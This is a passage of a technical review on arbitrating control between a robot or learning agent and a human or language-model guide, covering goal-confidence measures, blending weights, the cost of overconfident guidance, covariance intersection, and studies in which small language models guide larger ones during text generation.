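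Such ties are common in practice. In one of the two mazes that Najar and colleagues simulated, some squares have several equally good moves. They also point out that the robot may settle on one good route while the teacher's gestures describe another. Because the robot works out what gestures mean from its own learning, it can then misinterpret them. If it learns to read "east" as "north" in a square where both moves are good, it may go north in a square where only east is right. The gesture policy's gap could be large even though the interpretation is wrong.

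*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) uses ties deliberately. The robot learns by trial and error to give the human more control at decision points, where there are two ways round an obstacle or two possible goals. It finds these points by checking whether its distribution over directions has more than one peak.

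This makes sense if the human is competent, because both routes are acceptable to the robot and the human may have a reason to prefer one. But a small gap doesn't mean the policy is likely to be wrong, so it is a weak reason to obey a guide whose advice may be bad.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach measures how closely the current situation resembles the policy's training data. A neural network turns the camera images into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system measures its distance to the nearest embeddings from training. Learned policies tend to fail in unfamiliar conditions, so a large distance is a useful warning.

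A small distance is much weaker evidence that the policy is right. On the cup task, the training demonstrations covered both bins, so the distance is small when the policy carries the cup to the clean bin, even if the user wants the other one. The instruction isn't among the policy's inputs, so it can't affect the distance. A large distance can also be misleading. A new tablecloth might move the embedding far from the training data without making the cup any harder to carry.

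### Relative and absolute confidence

The earlier drying-rack example shows a general problem with goal probabilities. The robot gave the clean bin about 99% because the user's movement was a hundred times more likely for that bin than for the dirty one. Dividing by the total keeps only this ratio, so likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.005 give the same 99% as 0.0001 and 0.000001, even though with the smaller pair neither bin explains the movement well. The 99% is a relative confidence, which compares the clean bin with the other goals on the list. To decide whether to help at all, the robot needs an absolute confidence, which measures how well the clean bin explains the movement regardless of the other goals.

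The raw likelihood doesn't work as an absolute measure because it shrinks as the movement gets longer. If each step of a well-aimed movement has a probability of 0.5, twenty steps together have a probability of about 0.000001, the same as the poor match above. Another option is to add "some other goal" to the list. If the movement had a likelihood of 0.001 under "some other goal", the clean bin's probability would fall from 99% to 9%. But someone has to decide what movements to expect from a user whose goal is unknown, and the resulting probability depends heavily on that choice.

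### Estimating how well a goal fits

Zurek and colleagues solve this by measuring how inefficient the user's movement would be if the user wanted a given goal. They start from a common model of a noisily rational user, in which cheaper paths are exponentially more likely:

P(path | goal, β) ∝ e^(−β × cost of path)

The parameter β sets how closely the user follows the best path. When β is high, nearly all the probability is on low-cost paths, and at β = 0 all paths are equally likely. Most earlier systems that infer goals this way fix β in advance, often at 1. Zurek and colleagues estimate it from the user's movement, separately for each goal.

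Let S be the suboptimality of the path so far, which is the same quantity as the detour above. After t time steps with k numbers controlling the arm at each step, an approximation gives

P(path so far | goal, β) ≈ constant × β^(tk/2) × e^(−βS)

As β increases, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. To find the β that makes the path most likely, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

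tk / (2β) − S = 0, so β = tk / (2S)

A user who wastes little effort on the way to a goal gives that goal a high β. Dividing S by t corrects for the fact that small errors add up over a longer movement. Zurek and colleagues also include a prior that favours low values of β, which adds a constant λ to S and stops β from becoming infinite when the path is perfect:

β = tk / (2(S + λ))

The robot picks the most likely goal and sets the user's share to

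w = min(1, 1/β)

If even the best goal has a β of 1 or less, the user keeps full control. The table shows worked examples for two invented movements with t = 20, k = 3 and λ = 1. The goal probabilities use the ordinary method with β fixed at 1.

| User is heading for | S for clean bin | S for dirty bin | Probability of clean bin | β for clean bin | User's share w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bin | 2 | 6.6 | 99% | 10 | 0.1 |
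| Drying rack | 39 | 43.6 | 99% | 0.75 | 1 |

The relative confidence is the same in both rows because the two values of S differ by the same amount in each. The values of β differ because one movement is efficient for the clean bin and the other isn't.

For comparison, Zurek and colleagues also give a rule that uses the goal probability directly. With n goals, of which the likeliest has probability P, it is

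α = (nP − 1) / (n − 1)

Elsewhere in the paper α is the user's share, but this formula gives the robot's share. It is 0 when all the goals are equally likely and 1 when the robot is certain. The user's share is therefore w = 1 − α, which is 0.02 for two goals and P = 99%. This matches the simulation described earlier, in which the user lost all control. A robot that used the printed formula for the user's share would take control when it couldn't distinguish the goals and give it up when it was certain.

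β is not a calibrated probability. A β of 10 does not correspond to any particular chance of having the right goal, and its value depends on the units of cost. If the costs in the table are in centimetres, converting them to millimetres without changing λ raises the user's share in the first row from 0.1 to 0.7. Designers have to choose the scale so that normal steering towards a known goal gives a β well above 1.

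A good fit can also be a coincidence. If the user is reaching for a drying rack directly behind the clean bin, the early part of the movement is also an efficient way to reach the bin. The robot then has a high β for the clean bin, and may take control and stop there.

### Known and unknown goals on a simulated arm

Zurek and colleagues tested their method with 11 people, most of whom had a technical background. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they used a simulated arm, which participants controlled with a keyboard. They compared the method with no assistance and with policy blending based on distance to the predicted goal.

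The three tasks were to move the arm to a goal on the robot's list, to move it to a goal that wasn't on the list, and to pour out a cup at an unlisted place. The researchers showed participants the intended path beforehand. They measured effort by the number of key presses, and error by the squared distance between the intended path and the one the arm took.

On the known goal, the choice of method significantly affected effort (F(2,30) = 104.93, p < .0001) and error (F(2,30) = 8.93, p = .0009). The β method beat no assistance on both (p < .0001 for effort and p = .0013 for error) and was about as good as policy blending in a non-inferiority test. Estimating β therefore reduced the robot's help only slightly, if at all, when its list was complete.

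On the two unknown tasks, the choice of assistance method again affected effort (F(2,62) = 11.83, p < .0001) and error (F(2,62) = 6.12, p = .0038). The β method now led to less effort (p = .0005) and less error (p = .005) than policy blending. It performed much like no assistance, as it should, because a low β returns control to the user. Participants did not find it helpful at this stage, and they rated every method poorly.

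The researchers also measured how smooth the movements were, and policy blending produced smoother ones on the pouring task. They attribute this to the robot dragging users to the wrong goal and preventing them from pouring. Smoothness alone is therefore a bad test of assistance, because a robot can produce smooth movements by overruling its user.

When β is low for every known goal, the system can ask for demonstrations and add the new goal to its list. After five demonstrations per task, the β method required less effort than no assistance on both tasks. It also made the movements more efficient for pouring.

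These results support returning control when nothing on the list fits, but the participants compared β with distance, not with goal probability. Zurek and colleagues tested the probability rule only on a single ideal path. They left it out of the user study because it failed so clearly on that path.

They acknowledge that a very noisy user heading for a known goal could look like someone doing something new. Suppose shaky control adds 2 to the suboptimality at each of the 20 steps in the first row of the table. S rises from 2 to 42, β falls to 0.70, and the user gets full control, even though the robot had the right goal. The method then withdraws help from someone who may need it more than a steady user does.

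Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee's recommendations conflict in this case. A low β can mean either that the goal is missing from the list, so the user should get less help, or that the user is struggling and should get more, and the estimate alone can't distinguish the two.

### Combining three signals

One response is to use several signals, so that one can compensate when another fails. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this while collecting training data for robot policies. It builds on HG-DAgger, in which a person watches a policy run, takes full control to correct it, and then retrains it on the corrections. BlenDAgger instead blends the person's movement with the policy's during each correction, and the policy runs alone the rest of the time.

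The weight depends on three quantities:

- Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two movements, the same measure that SAPS uses.
- Familiarity is one minus the scaled distance from the current observation's embedding to the tenth-nearest one in the training data.
- Push is the strength of the person's input, from 0 to 1.

The policy's target share, which the paper calls α, is

α = f(similarity) × f(familiarity), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − push − 0.5)))

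and w = 1 − α. Because the formula multiplies two terms, either low similarity or low familiarity is enough to give the person control. The system computes separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. It also averages each new target with the previous weight, so that control doesn't change too suddenly.

Suppose both sources' actions point in the same direction in a completely familiar scene. A gentle push of 0.2 gives the person a weight w of 0.09, a half-strength push gives 0.75, and a full push gives almost 1. If familiarity drops to 0.2, even the gentle push gives 0.99.

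This handles the case where familiarity alone fails. If the policy is carrying the cup to the wrong bin in a familiar scene, the person can push the other way, and low similarity gives them control. As with SAPS, though, an accidental push also gives the person control, and a gentle push to slow the cup gives them very little.

Smith and Sun's team measured how well the policy performed on its own after training on the corrections. Two of the researchers served as the expert demonstrators, giving five rounds of corrections with each method. On real robot arms, BlenDAgger raised the success rate to 50% for scooping almonds, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger, and to 70% for putting a can in a cupboard, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the differences are seven and six successes. BlenDAgger was also ahead in every earlier round on both tasks.

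In simulation, blending ended with higher scores on preparing coffee (27% against 19%) and thawing food in a microwave (12% against 5%). On a simpler pick-and-place task, both methods levelled off at about 90%. Blending also made the changes of control at the start and end of corrections 57% smoother.

Fourteen novices then tried both methods on the real arms. With BlenDAgger, they finished successful attempts faster and spent fewer time steps correcting the robot, but their reported workload did not clearly differ between the methods. Policies trained on their BlenDAgger corrections did better in three of four comparisons with HG-DAgger, although novices' corrections improved the policies less than experts' corrections did.

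To find out how much the weight contributed, Smith and colleagues removed parts of the formula and repeated three rounds of training on the coffee task. They also measured how long the arm took to nearly match the direction and speed the person wanted.

| Weight during corrections | Success after round 2 | Success after round 3 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control for the person (HG-DAgger) | 2% | 5% | 0.15 s |
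| All three signals | 15% | 27% | 0.20 s |
| Without familiarity | 14% | 16% | 0.28 s |
| Without similarity | 15% | 22% | 0.20 s |
| Without push | 13% | 17% | 0.20 s |
| Fixed even split | 13% | 15% | 1.15 s |

The full formula did best after round 3, but after round 2 a fixed even split was nearly as good. Smith and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement over HG-DAgger came from blending itself, more than from any particular weight. The confidence signals had a clearer effect on the delay. The arm took more than a second to respond properly with the even split, but with all three signals it responded about as quickly as under full manual control.

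## What overconfidence does to the combined action

A robot that gives its guidance the wrong weight can perform worse than if it had ignored the guidance, and in a simple case algebra shows when that happens. The figures below are original calculations with invented inputs, except those attributed to a named study.

### Averaging two estimates

Suppose the arm is above the correct bin and has to choose a sideways position at which to release the cup. The base policy suggests one position and the guide suggests another. Both are unbiased, so over many attempts their errors to the left and right balance out, and the two sources' errors are independent. Let B be the base policy's variance, which is the average squared distance between its suggestion and the best position, and let G be the guide's. The weighted average then has an expected squared error of

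error = (1 − w)²B + w²G

*An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* covers the standard method for combining noisy measurements. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) proves that the error is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. For two sources this gives

best w = B / (B + G)

which is the weight Trautman derives from two bell curves. At w = 0, the error is B. Setting the formula equal to B and solving for w gives one other solution:

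w = 2B / (B + G)

This is exactly twice the best weight. Below it, the guide helps. Above it, the robot would do better with no guide.

If B = 1 and G = 4, in square centimetres, the policy is typically off by 1 cm and the guide by 2 cm. When the guide's stated variance is correct, w is 0.2 and the error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which is lower than the policy's own error of 1 even though the guide is much less accurate. If the guide instead states a variance of 0.25, as if it were typically off by half a centimetre, the same rule sets w to 0.8 and the error rises to 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.6. The system also uses the stated variance to calculate a variance of 0.2 for its combined estimate, but the true value is 13 times as large.

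The table shows how the result changes with the guide's claim. Its true variance is 4 in every row.

| Guide's claimed variance | w | Actual error | Error the system expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.60 | 0.20 |

The combined action becomes worse than the policy alone once the guide's claimed variance falls below 1.5, or in general below (G − B)/2. At 1.5, the guide's claimed variance is still higher than the policy's, but blending no longer helps.

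Squared error can understate the damage when a task has a sharp limit. Suppose the cup must land within 3 cm of the centre of the bin and the errors follow a bell curve. The arm misses about once in 370 attempts with the policy alone, but about once in 16 with the overconfident guide.

### Too much confidence and too little

If the guide's stated variance is 0.25, it is 16 times too small, and if it is 64, it is 16 times too large. The overconfident value adds 1.8 to the best achievable error, while the underconfident one adds 0.17. In this example, overconfidence can raise the error to 4, but underconfidence can't raise it above 1, because at most it reduces w to zero, which leaves the policy's action unchanged.

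Overconfidence can do more harm than underconfidence because the best weight, 0.2, is closer to 0 than to 1. A weight that is too high adds the same error as one that is too low by the same amount, (B + G) × (w − best w)². But underconfidence can lower w by at most 0.2, while overconfidence can raise it by up to 0.8.

This asymmetry disappears if the guide is at least as accurate as the policy. Twice the best weight is then 1 or more, so no amount of overconfidence in the guide can make the blend worse than the policy alone. Overconfidence can still lose the benefit of combining the two. With B = G = 1, an even split has an error of 0.5, while giving the guide full weight has an error of 1.

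The policy can also be the overconfident party. If the variances are swapped, so that the policy's is 4 and the guide's is 1, and the policy claims 0.25, then w is 0.2 when it should be 0.8. The error is again 2.6, although following the guide alone would have given 1. Someone who compared the blend only with the unaided policy, whose error is 4, would conclude that the system was working well.

If both sources understate their variances by the same factor, w doesn't change, because it depends only on their ratio. The robot still moves to the right place but underestimates its error. That matters if it uses the expected error to decide whether to ask for help, or if more evidence arrives later. Zamani, Trumpf and Manzie (2023), in *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods*, warn that a combined variance that is too small makes later corrections harder. For example, if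 the system with an expected error of 0.2 receives a third, independent estimate with an accurate variance of 1, it gives that estimate a weight of only 0.17. Its actual error falls from 2.6 to 1.8, whereas relying on the third estimate alone would have given an error of 1.

Engineers have long preferred to overstate variances. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) describes using upper estimates as standard practice and cites a 1970 book by Jazwinski as showing that it does not undermine the Kalman filter. But underconfident advice can still do harm, which Dagenais and David (2025) measured in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*. Their agent learned by trial and error to cross a 12-by-12 grid representing a frozen lake, with holes in a fifth of the tiles. Before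 it started, a simulated adviser with a full map rated every tile. The researchers kept the ratings the same and varied only the uncertainty attached to them.

When the advice had a stated uncertainty of zero, the agent crossed the lake in about 9,900 of 10,000 attempts. At 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, it crossed about 7,970 times, and at 0.8 about 1,500 times. An agent without advice crossed about 700 times. So the most uncertain advice lost most of the benefit but did not, on average, do worse than no advice. Only the agent whose adviser rated just the holes and the goal did worse, crossing about 520 times at 0.8. Dagenais and David report no statistically significant differences between advised and unadvised agents at that level, so this is weak evidence of harm.

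Some of the lost benefit may come from how the method represents the learned policy. The method splits each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. An untrained agent gives each of the four directions a probability of 25%, but the method records this with an uncertainty of zero, as if there were good evidence that the directions were equal. Suppose the adviser correctly recommends stepping onto the goal, with an uncertainty of 0.8. The formula raises that direction from 25% to 29%, before a final rescaling. If the method had recorded the untrained policy as completely uncertain, the same advice would have raised it to 40%.

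### Bias

A guide can report its spread correctly and still be overconfident. Suppose its camera sits slightly crooked, so its suggestions cluster tightly around a point 1.94 cm to the left of the best position. If the policy is unbiased, the error becomes

error = (1 − w)²B + w²(G + bias²)

A guide with a variance of 0.25 and a bias of 1.94 has an average squared error of 0.25 + 1.94², or about 4. An engineer who asked it the same question many times would measure only the 0.25, because every answer contains the same bias. The blend would then set w to 0.8 and have an average squared error of 2.6, the same as if the guide had misreported its variance.

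Averaging more answers from the guide increases the error. If the random errors in ten answers are independent, their average has a variance of 0.025, so the guide's weight w rises to 0.98. Averaging doesn't change the bias, so the error rises to 3.6. A guide's answers can agree with one another and still be wrong. Comparing them with known correct positions would reveal the bias, and a constant bias is easy to subtract.

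### Errors that both sources share

The calculation so far assumes that the policy's errors reveal nothing about the guide's. On the cup task, both use camera images. Glare that makes the bin look further left than it is could mislead both in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, from −1 to 1, the formula gains a third term:

error = (1 − w)²B + w²G + 2w(1 − w)ρ√(BG)

If both stated variances are correct in the earlier example (B = 1, G = 4), the rule for independent sources sets w to 0.2. When the correlation ρ between the sources' errors is 0.5, the combined error is 1.12, compared with 1 for the policy alone. The best weight is then zero, because the guide adds nothing that would help correct the policy. At w = 0.2, blending gives a larger error than the policy alone once ρ exceeds about 0.31. Even a perfectly calibrated guide can therefore increase the error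 if the arbitration rule treats correlated errors as independent.

Shared errors also arise when one piece of information reaches the system by two routes. Trautman objects to one such case, in which the system uses a joystick movement to guess the goal and then uses it again in the blend. Zamani and colleagues describe the same problem among networked sensors, where an estimate one sensor receives may depend on information it sent out earlier. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the example of connected cars and ground stations that pass estimates to each other until nobody can tell which sensor supplied which information.

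The correlation between the two errors is usually unknown, but if it is known, the weight can account for it. For B = 1 and G = 4, negative correlation makes the guide more useful because the errors partly cancel.

### A cautious rule for unknown correlation

Covariance intersection is a rule for combining two estimates without knowing how their errors are related. In one dimension, the ordinary rule for independent sources adds up their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance:

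1/V = 1/B + 1/G

Here V is the variance the system expects after combining. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

1/V = (1 − ω)/B + ω/G

The number ω lies between 0 and 1 and determines the guidance weight w through the formula w = ωV/G. The usual method is to choose the ω that makes V smallest.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates, each with a reported variance of 1. Adding their precisions gives a combined variance of 0.5, which is correct if the errors are independent but too low if one estimate is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1 for every choice of the weight ω, so the reported precision doesn't increase.

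For single numbers, the rule can be too cautious to be much use. Forsling and colleagues work through variances of 1 and 4, the same as in the cup example, and V is smallest when the rule relies entirely on the better source. The arm would then ignore its guide and keep an error variance of 1, when independent errors would have allowed 0.8. *State Estimation* (2026) names this pessimism as the method's drawback and says the method cannot use independent information in the two sources.

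Covariance intersection does better when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose the policy has a variance of 1 sideways and 4 forwards, while the guide has 4 sideways and 1 forwards, so each has a total variance of 5. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction, for a total of 3.2. The rule for independent sources gives 0.8 in each, for a total of 1.6. In this symmetrical case both rules send the arm to the same place, with a guidance weight of 0.2 sideways and 0.8 forwards. They differ only in their error estimates, and the estimate from covariance intersection is safe for any correlation between the sources.

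Covariance intersection allows for unknown correlation between sources, but it does not protect against an overconfident one. Its guarantee holds only if neither input understates its own variance, as Forsling and colleagues state. Suppose again that the guide reports a variance of 0.25 when its true variance is 4. Covariance intersection then gives the guide full control, and the error is 4, compared with 2.6 under the ordinary rule. A system that switches entirely to the source with the lowest reported variance gives the other source no weight, so that source cannot reduce the error when the report is wrong.

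Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that, within its assumptions, the method gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though not necessarily for three or more. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends the method for cases such as reusing an old map as prior information, where treating the sources as independent would produce overconfidence.

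Zamani and colleagues use a method related to covariance intersection. It treats each estimate as a region that should contain the true position. Its predicted error is lower than covariance intersection's whenever the two estimates differ, and it falls further as they move apart. This is reasonable if both regions contain the true position, because regions that are further apart overlap less. With an overconfident guide, however, the predicted error would fall when the disagreement should have raised it.

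As a safeguard, their algorithm has each sensor discard any message whose region doesn't overlap its own at all. On the cup task, a policy with a stated error of at most 1 cm would discard guidance that has a stated error of at most half a centimetre but points to a spot 4 cm away. At least one of those error bounds must be wrong, but the check can't show which. Because it always keeps the receiver's own estimate, an overconfident policy would go on discarding good guidance.

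### Choosing between two bins

A choice between two bins can't be averaged, but a guide's overstated confidence can still determine which bin the cup goes in. Suppose the base policy gives the clean bin 80% and the dirty bin 20%. The guide names the dirty bin with 98% confidence, although its record warrants only 60%. The table compares multiplying the two sources' probabilities with mixing them. In the mixture, the guide's weight, w, is one minus the entropy of its probabilities in bits, which is 0.86 for a claim of 98% and 0.03 for a claim of 60%.

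| Rule | Dirty bin at the claimed 98% | Dirty bin at the warranted 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probabilities | 92% | 27% |
| Mix them, with w = 1 − entropy | 87% | 21% |

Under both rules, the false claim sends the cup to the dirty bin, and the honest one leaves it with the clean bin.

If the two sources always have these levels of confidence and the robot takes the likelier bin, it follows the overconfident guide in every disagreement. Its accuracy falls from the policy's 80% to the guide's 60%. Under multiplication, this loss happens all at once when the guide's claimed confidence passes 80%, rather than building up gradually as in the averaging example.

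A calibrated 60% guide never changes the choice here, so it doesn't improve accuracy, but it does help the robot judge when it may be wrong. If the errors are independent, the multiplied probability for the policy's choice is 86% when the guide agrees and 73% when it doesn't, which could help the robot decide when to ask. The guide could also correct the policy's choice in cases where the policy is only 55% sure.

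Multiplication counts shared evidence twice in the same way that adding precisions does. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, call it the optimal way to combine probabilities from conditionally independent sources, meaning sources whose errors are unrelated once the right answer is fixed. They use it to combine an agent's own policy with a teacher's "right" and "wrong" labels. If each label is correct with probability C, and an action has n more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is

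Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + (1 − C)ⁿ)

With C = 0.6, ten "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give a 98% probability that the action is right. That is reasonable if the labels are ten separate judgements. If the teacher made one judgement and repeated it ten times, the probability should still be 60%, and the system itself has created the overconfident guide in the table.

### A test with an unreliable teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested their method, Advise, in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A simulated teacher labelled the agent's actions, and the researchers controlled how often it gave labels and how often those labels were correct. Advise used the teacher's reliability, C, directly. The three rival methods did not model reliability explicitly. They used the labels to set numerical rewards or to give the teacher temporary control, and the researchers had tuned the strength of these effects for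 perfect labels.

In one condition, the teacher labelled every action but was right only 55% of the time. The results for Pac-Man are relative to an agent with no teacher, which scores zero:

| Method | What the labels do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Multiply the policy, according to C | −0.01 |
| Action Biasing | Raise or lower an action's estimated value during selection | −0.33 |
| Reward Shaping | Add to or subtract from the agent's reward | −0.47 |
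| Control Sharing | Sometimes hand the choice of action to the teacher | −2.87 |

All three methods tuned for a perfect teacher did worse than no guidance, and Control Sharing, which hands over control, did worst by far. Advise matched the unguided agent, as the calculations would predict for a weak source weighted by its true reliability. In Frogger, only Control Sharing fell below the baseline, at −0.32. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that the three methods might have done better with other settings. The comparison therefore shows how they perform when tuned for a more reliable teacher than they have, against a method given the teacher's actual reliability.

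It is less clear how accurate the estimate of C has to be. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper thought Advise was not very sensitive to it. This is plausible, since for any C above 0.5, a surplus of "right" labels counts in an action's favour, and C only sets how strongly. The averaging example also tolerates some overconfidence. If the guide there claimed a variance of 2 instead of 4, the error would still be only 0.89.

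### Fifty steps

A robot acts many times in a row, so small chances of disaster add up. Suppose the guide contradicts the policy on 5% of steps, is wrong in 40% of those cases, and always gets its way because it is overconfident. The chance of a wrong override is then 2% per step. If every wrong override is fatal to the task and the steps are independent, the chance of surviving n steps is

survival = (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

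With a fatal override rate of 2% per step, the robot has a 36% chance of surviving 50 steps. To raise that chance to 95%, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1% per step.

Most of these assumptions fail in real tasks. The most important is probably that errors are fatal. On Dagenais and David's frozen lake, stepping into a hole ends the attempt, but a step in the wrong direction over solid ice only wastes time. Likewise, the arm can carry the cup towards the wrong bin and turn back, as long as it hasn't let go. If the robot recovers from nine wrong overrides in ten, the fatal rate falls to 0.2% per step and survival rises to 90%. But recovery depends on detecting the error, and a guide that remains confidently wrong will keep overriding the policy's attempts to turn back.

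The risk also varies from step to step. If only five of the 50 steps can ruin the task, such as those around grasping and releasing the cup, survival is again about 90%. An average override rate can overstate or understate the risk, because the guide's reliability may vary too. For example, a guide that is reliable in open space may be at its worst near contact.

The steps also aren't independent. A guide that misinterprets the instruction tends to do so for the whole task. In the extreme case, it is wrong throughout 2% of tasks and never wrong in the others, which gives 98% survival with the same average error rate per step. But one error can also cause others. A wrong override may move the arm somewhere the policy's training didn't cover, where the policy is less reliable. The chance of failure then rises as the task goes on, so an error rate measured on single, familiar steps will be too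 low.

A 36% chance of surviving 50 steps is a poor result only if the policy would have done better alone. Suppose the policy alone had a 3% chance of a fatal error on each step. It would survive 50 steps only 22% of the time, so a guide that prevented all those errors but added a 2% chance of its own would be an improvement. A test of a guide therefore has to count both its wrong overrides and the failures it prevents.

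## Overconfident language models as guides

In two studies, a language model's own certainty set the guidance weight w. One model advised an agent in a grid world, and the other guided a larger language model as it generated text. In both studies, having a guide mattered far more than measuring its certainty.

### A key, a door and a goal

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square in a 4-by-4 grid. Its guide was BERT, an early language model that is small by today's standards. They trained BERT on 21,500 states of the grid to copy a planner that gave the best move, and it then chose the planner's move 90% of the time. The weight w was one minus the entropy of BERT's advice.

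To estimate the entropy, they used Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons in a network so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this going while the model is in use:

1. The system sends the same prompt through the network several times. On each pass, every neuron has a 10% chance of dropping out.
2. Each pass produces a probability for every action.
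3. The system averages these probabilities and computes the entropy of the average.

If two passes each give 90% to a different action, the average is close to an even split, so the entropy is high and w is low. But if BERT makes the same mistake on every pass, the average stays confident, just as averaging more answers doesn't remove a guide's bias.

The researchers trained each version of the system for 3,040 attempts and measured the area under the reward curve, which is larger when the agent earns more reward or starts earning it sooner.

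| Method | Area under the reward curve |
|---|---|
| Guide with dropout, w = 1 − entropy | 4,319 |
| Guide without dropout | 4,240 |
| Guide with dropout, w falling steadily from 1 to 0 | 2,978 |
| No guide | 938 |

The guide without dropout added about 3,300 to the area, and dropout added another 78, or about 2%. The ECE fell only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15. Every run used the same random seed, so the study can't show whether a 2% gain exceeds normal variation between runs.

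How the researchers measured the guide's confidence affected calibration much more. When they used the probability of the top action instead of one minus the entropy, the ECE with dropout was 0.26.

The falling weight's poor result is weak evidence that w should follow certainty, because this rule phased out the guide even though the guide was right nine times out of ten. A constant high weight would have been a more informative comparison, but the paper doesn't include one. The rewards also come from the agent and the guide acting together, so they don't show how well the agent had learned to act alone.

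The system did slightly worse in an easier 3-by-3 grid, with an area of 4,194. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison partly attribute this to greater overconfidence in the easier grid, but their measurements only partly support this. The ECE was slightly lower there, at 0.14. When the advice was wrong, the guide's uncertainty was above 50% in 75% of cases, compared with 80% in the larger grid, so its errors did come with fewer warnings. But it also made fewer errors, 7% against 10%, which works out to confidently wrong advice about 1.8% of the time in the small grid and 2% in the large one. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also suggest that the larger grid gives the agent a greater variety of states to learn from, which may be the better explanation.

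### Overconfidence or underconfidence

ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, which matters a lot in these studies. Stated confidence can't exceed 100%, so a guide's confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its error rate. If BERT was wrong 10% of the time on the states used to measure calibration, overconfidence accounts for at most 0.10 of its ECE of 0.15, and the remaining 0.05 or more must come from underconfidence.

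*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* repeated the design with a better-trained BERT, and dropout appeared to help more this time. The area under the reward curve was 2,055 with dropout and 1,706 without it, and the success rate in an 8-by-8 grid was 99.7% against 72.3%. ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But this guide matched the planner in 99.17% of states. If that accuracy held during the calibration test, the same limit is much tighter here, and overconfidence could explain less than 0.01 of either ECE value. Nearly all of the error would then be underconfidence, and the benefit may have come from giving a highly accurate guide more weight.

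This study also used a single seed, which makes any one of its results risky to rely on. With a dropout rate of 5% and four passes, the area was only 599, but raising either the number of passes to eight or the dropout rate to 10% brought it back to about 2,050. One unlucky run seems more likely than a real difference that large between such similar settings.

*Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision* (Merler, Bonetta and Magnini, 2025) used five seeds on an 8-by-8 frozen lake grid. All five agents learned the route with guidance, whereas without it some learned quickly and others earned almost no reward throughout training.

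Their arbitration rule does not take the guide's certainty into account. The guide can take over (w = 1) only when the entropy of the agent's own policy is above a threshold, and a random draw then determines whether it does. The guide was a vision-language model with four billion parameters that never solved the lake by itself. The agent stopped consulting it after about 18,000 of 500,000 training steps. The guide's bad advice did little lasting harm because the agent was still learning, so actions that led to poor rewards became less likely, but a robot arm that has finished learning lacks this protection.

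A rule like this fails when the agent is confidently wrong, because the agent then never consults the guide. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent's uncertainty is a poor measure of whether it needs advice. The paper explains that advice is useless in an unfamiliar state if every plausible estimate favours the same action, but can be valuable in a familiar state if a small change in the estimates would alter the agent's choice.

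### Small models guiding large ones

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can serve as a base policy whose actions are tokens. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) guided models of eight to nine billion parameters with smaller ones of one to two billion. Only the smaller models had been trained to follow instructions safely. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

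The starting point was NUDGING, a 2025 method by Fei, Razeghi and Singh. It keeps the base model's most probable token if that token's probability is at least 0.4, and otherwise replaces it with the guide's most probable token. This is a switching rule that sets the guide's weight w to 1 whenever the base model's top probability is below 0.4, regardless of the guide's reliability.

Gan and colleagues found that pairs of models in which the guide intervened more often tended to score worse. The correlation was statistically significant on three of six benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) and XSTest (safety). They suggest that bad advice leads to more advice. If the guide writes a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, the base model has to continue from the mistake and becomes unsure again, so the guide intervenes again.

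The correlation doesn't establish this, because interventions happen when the base model is unsure. A base model that is weak at mathematics would have more interventions and lower scores even with a good guide. Comparing two guides for the same base model removes this problem. On GSM8K, Llama scored 0.27 with Qwen as its guide, which intervened on about 22% of tokens, and 0.59 with Gemma, which intervened on about 15%, so the choice of guide clearly mattered. But Qwen's tokens might have been wrong, or acceptable but hard for Llama to continue from. Gan and colleagues tested for the second problem by checking how often the guide's token was among the base model's 50 most likely tokens. They found no significant link with performance, although nine pairs of models are too few to rule one out.

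They also tried rejecting all further guidance once the guide had supplied 15% of the tokens. Scores fell for all four pairs tested on GSM8K, for example from 0.54 to 0.46 when Qwen guided Gemma, which suggests that the interventions were not harmful in themselves. Even with Qwen intervening frequently, Llama scored higher than the 0.11 it scored alone. So although a high intervention rate is a reasonable warning sign, cutting the rate is a bad remedy.

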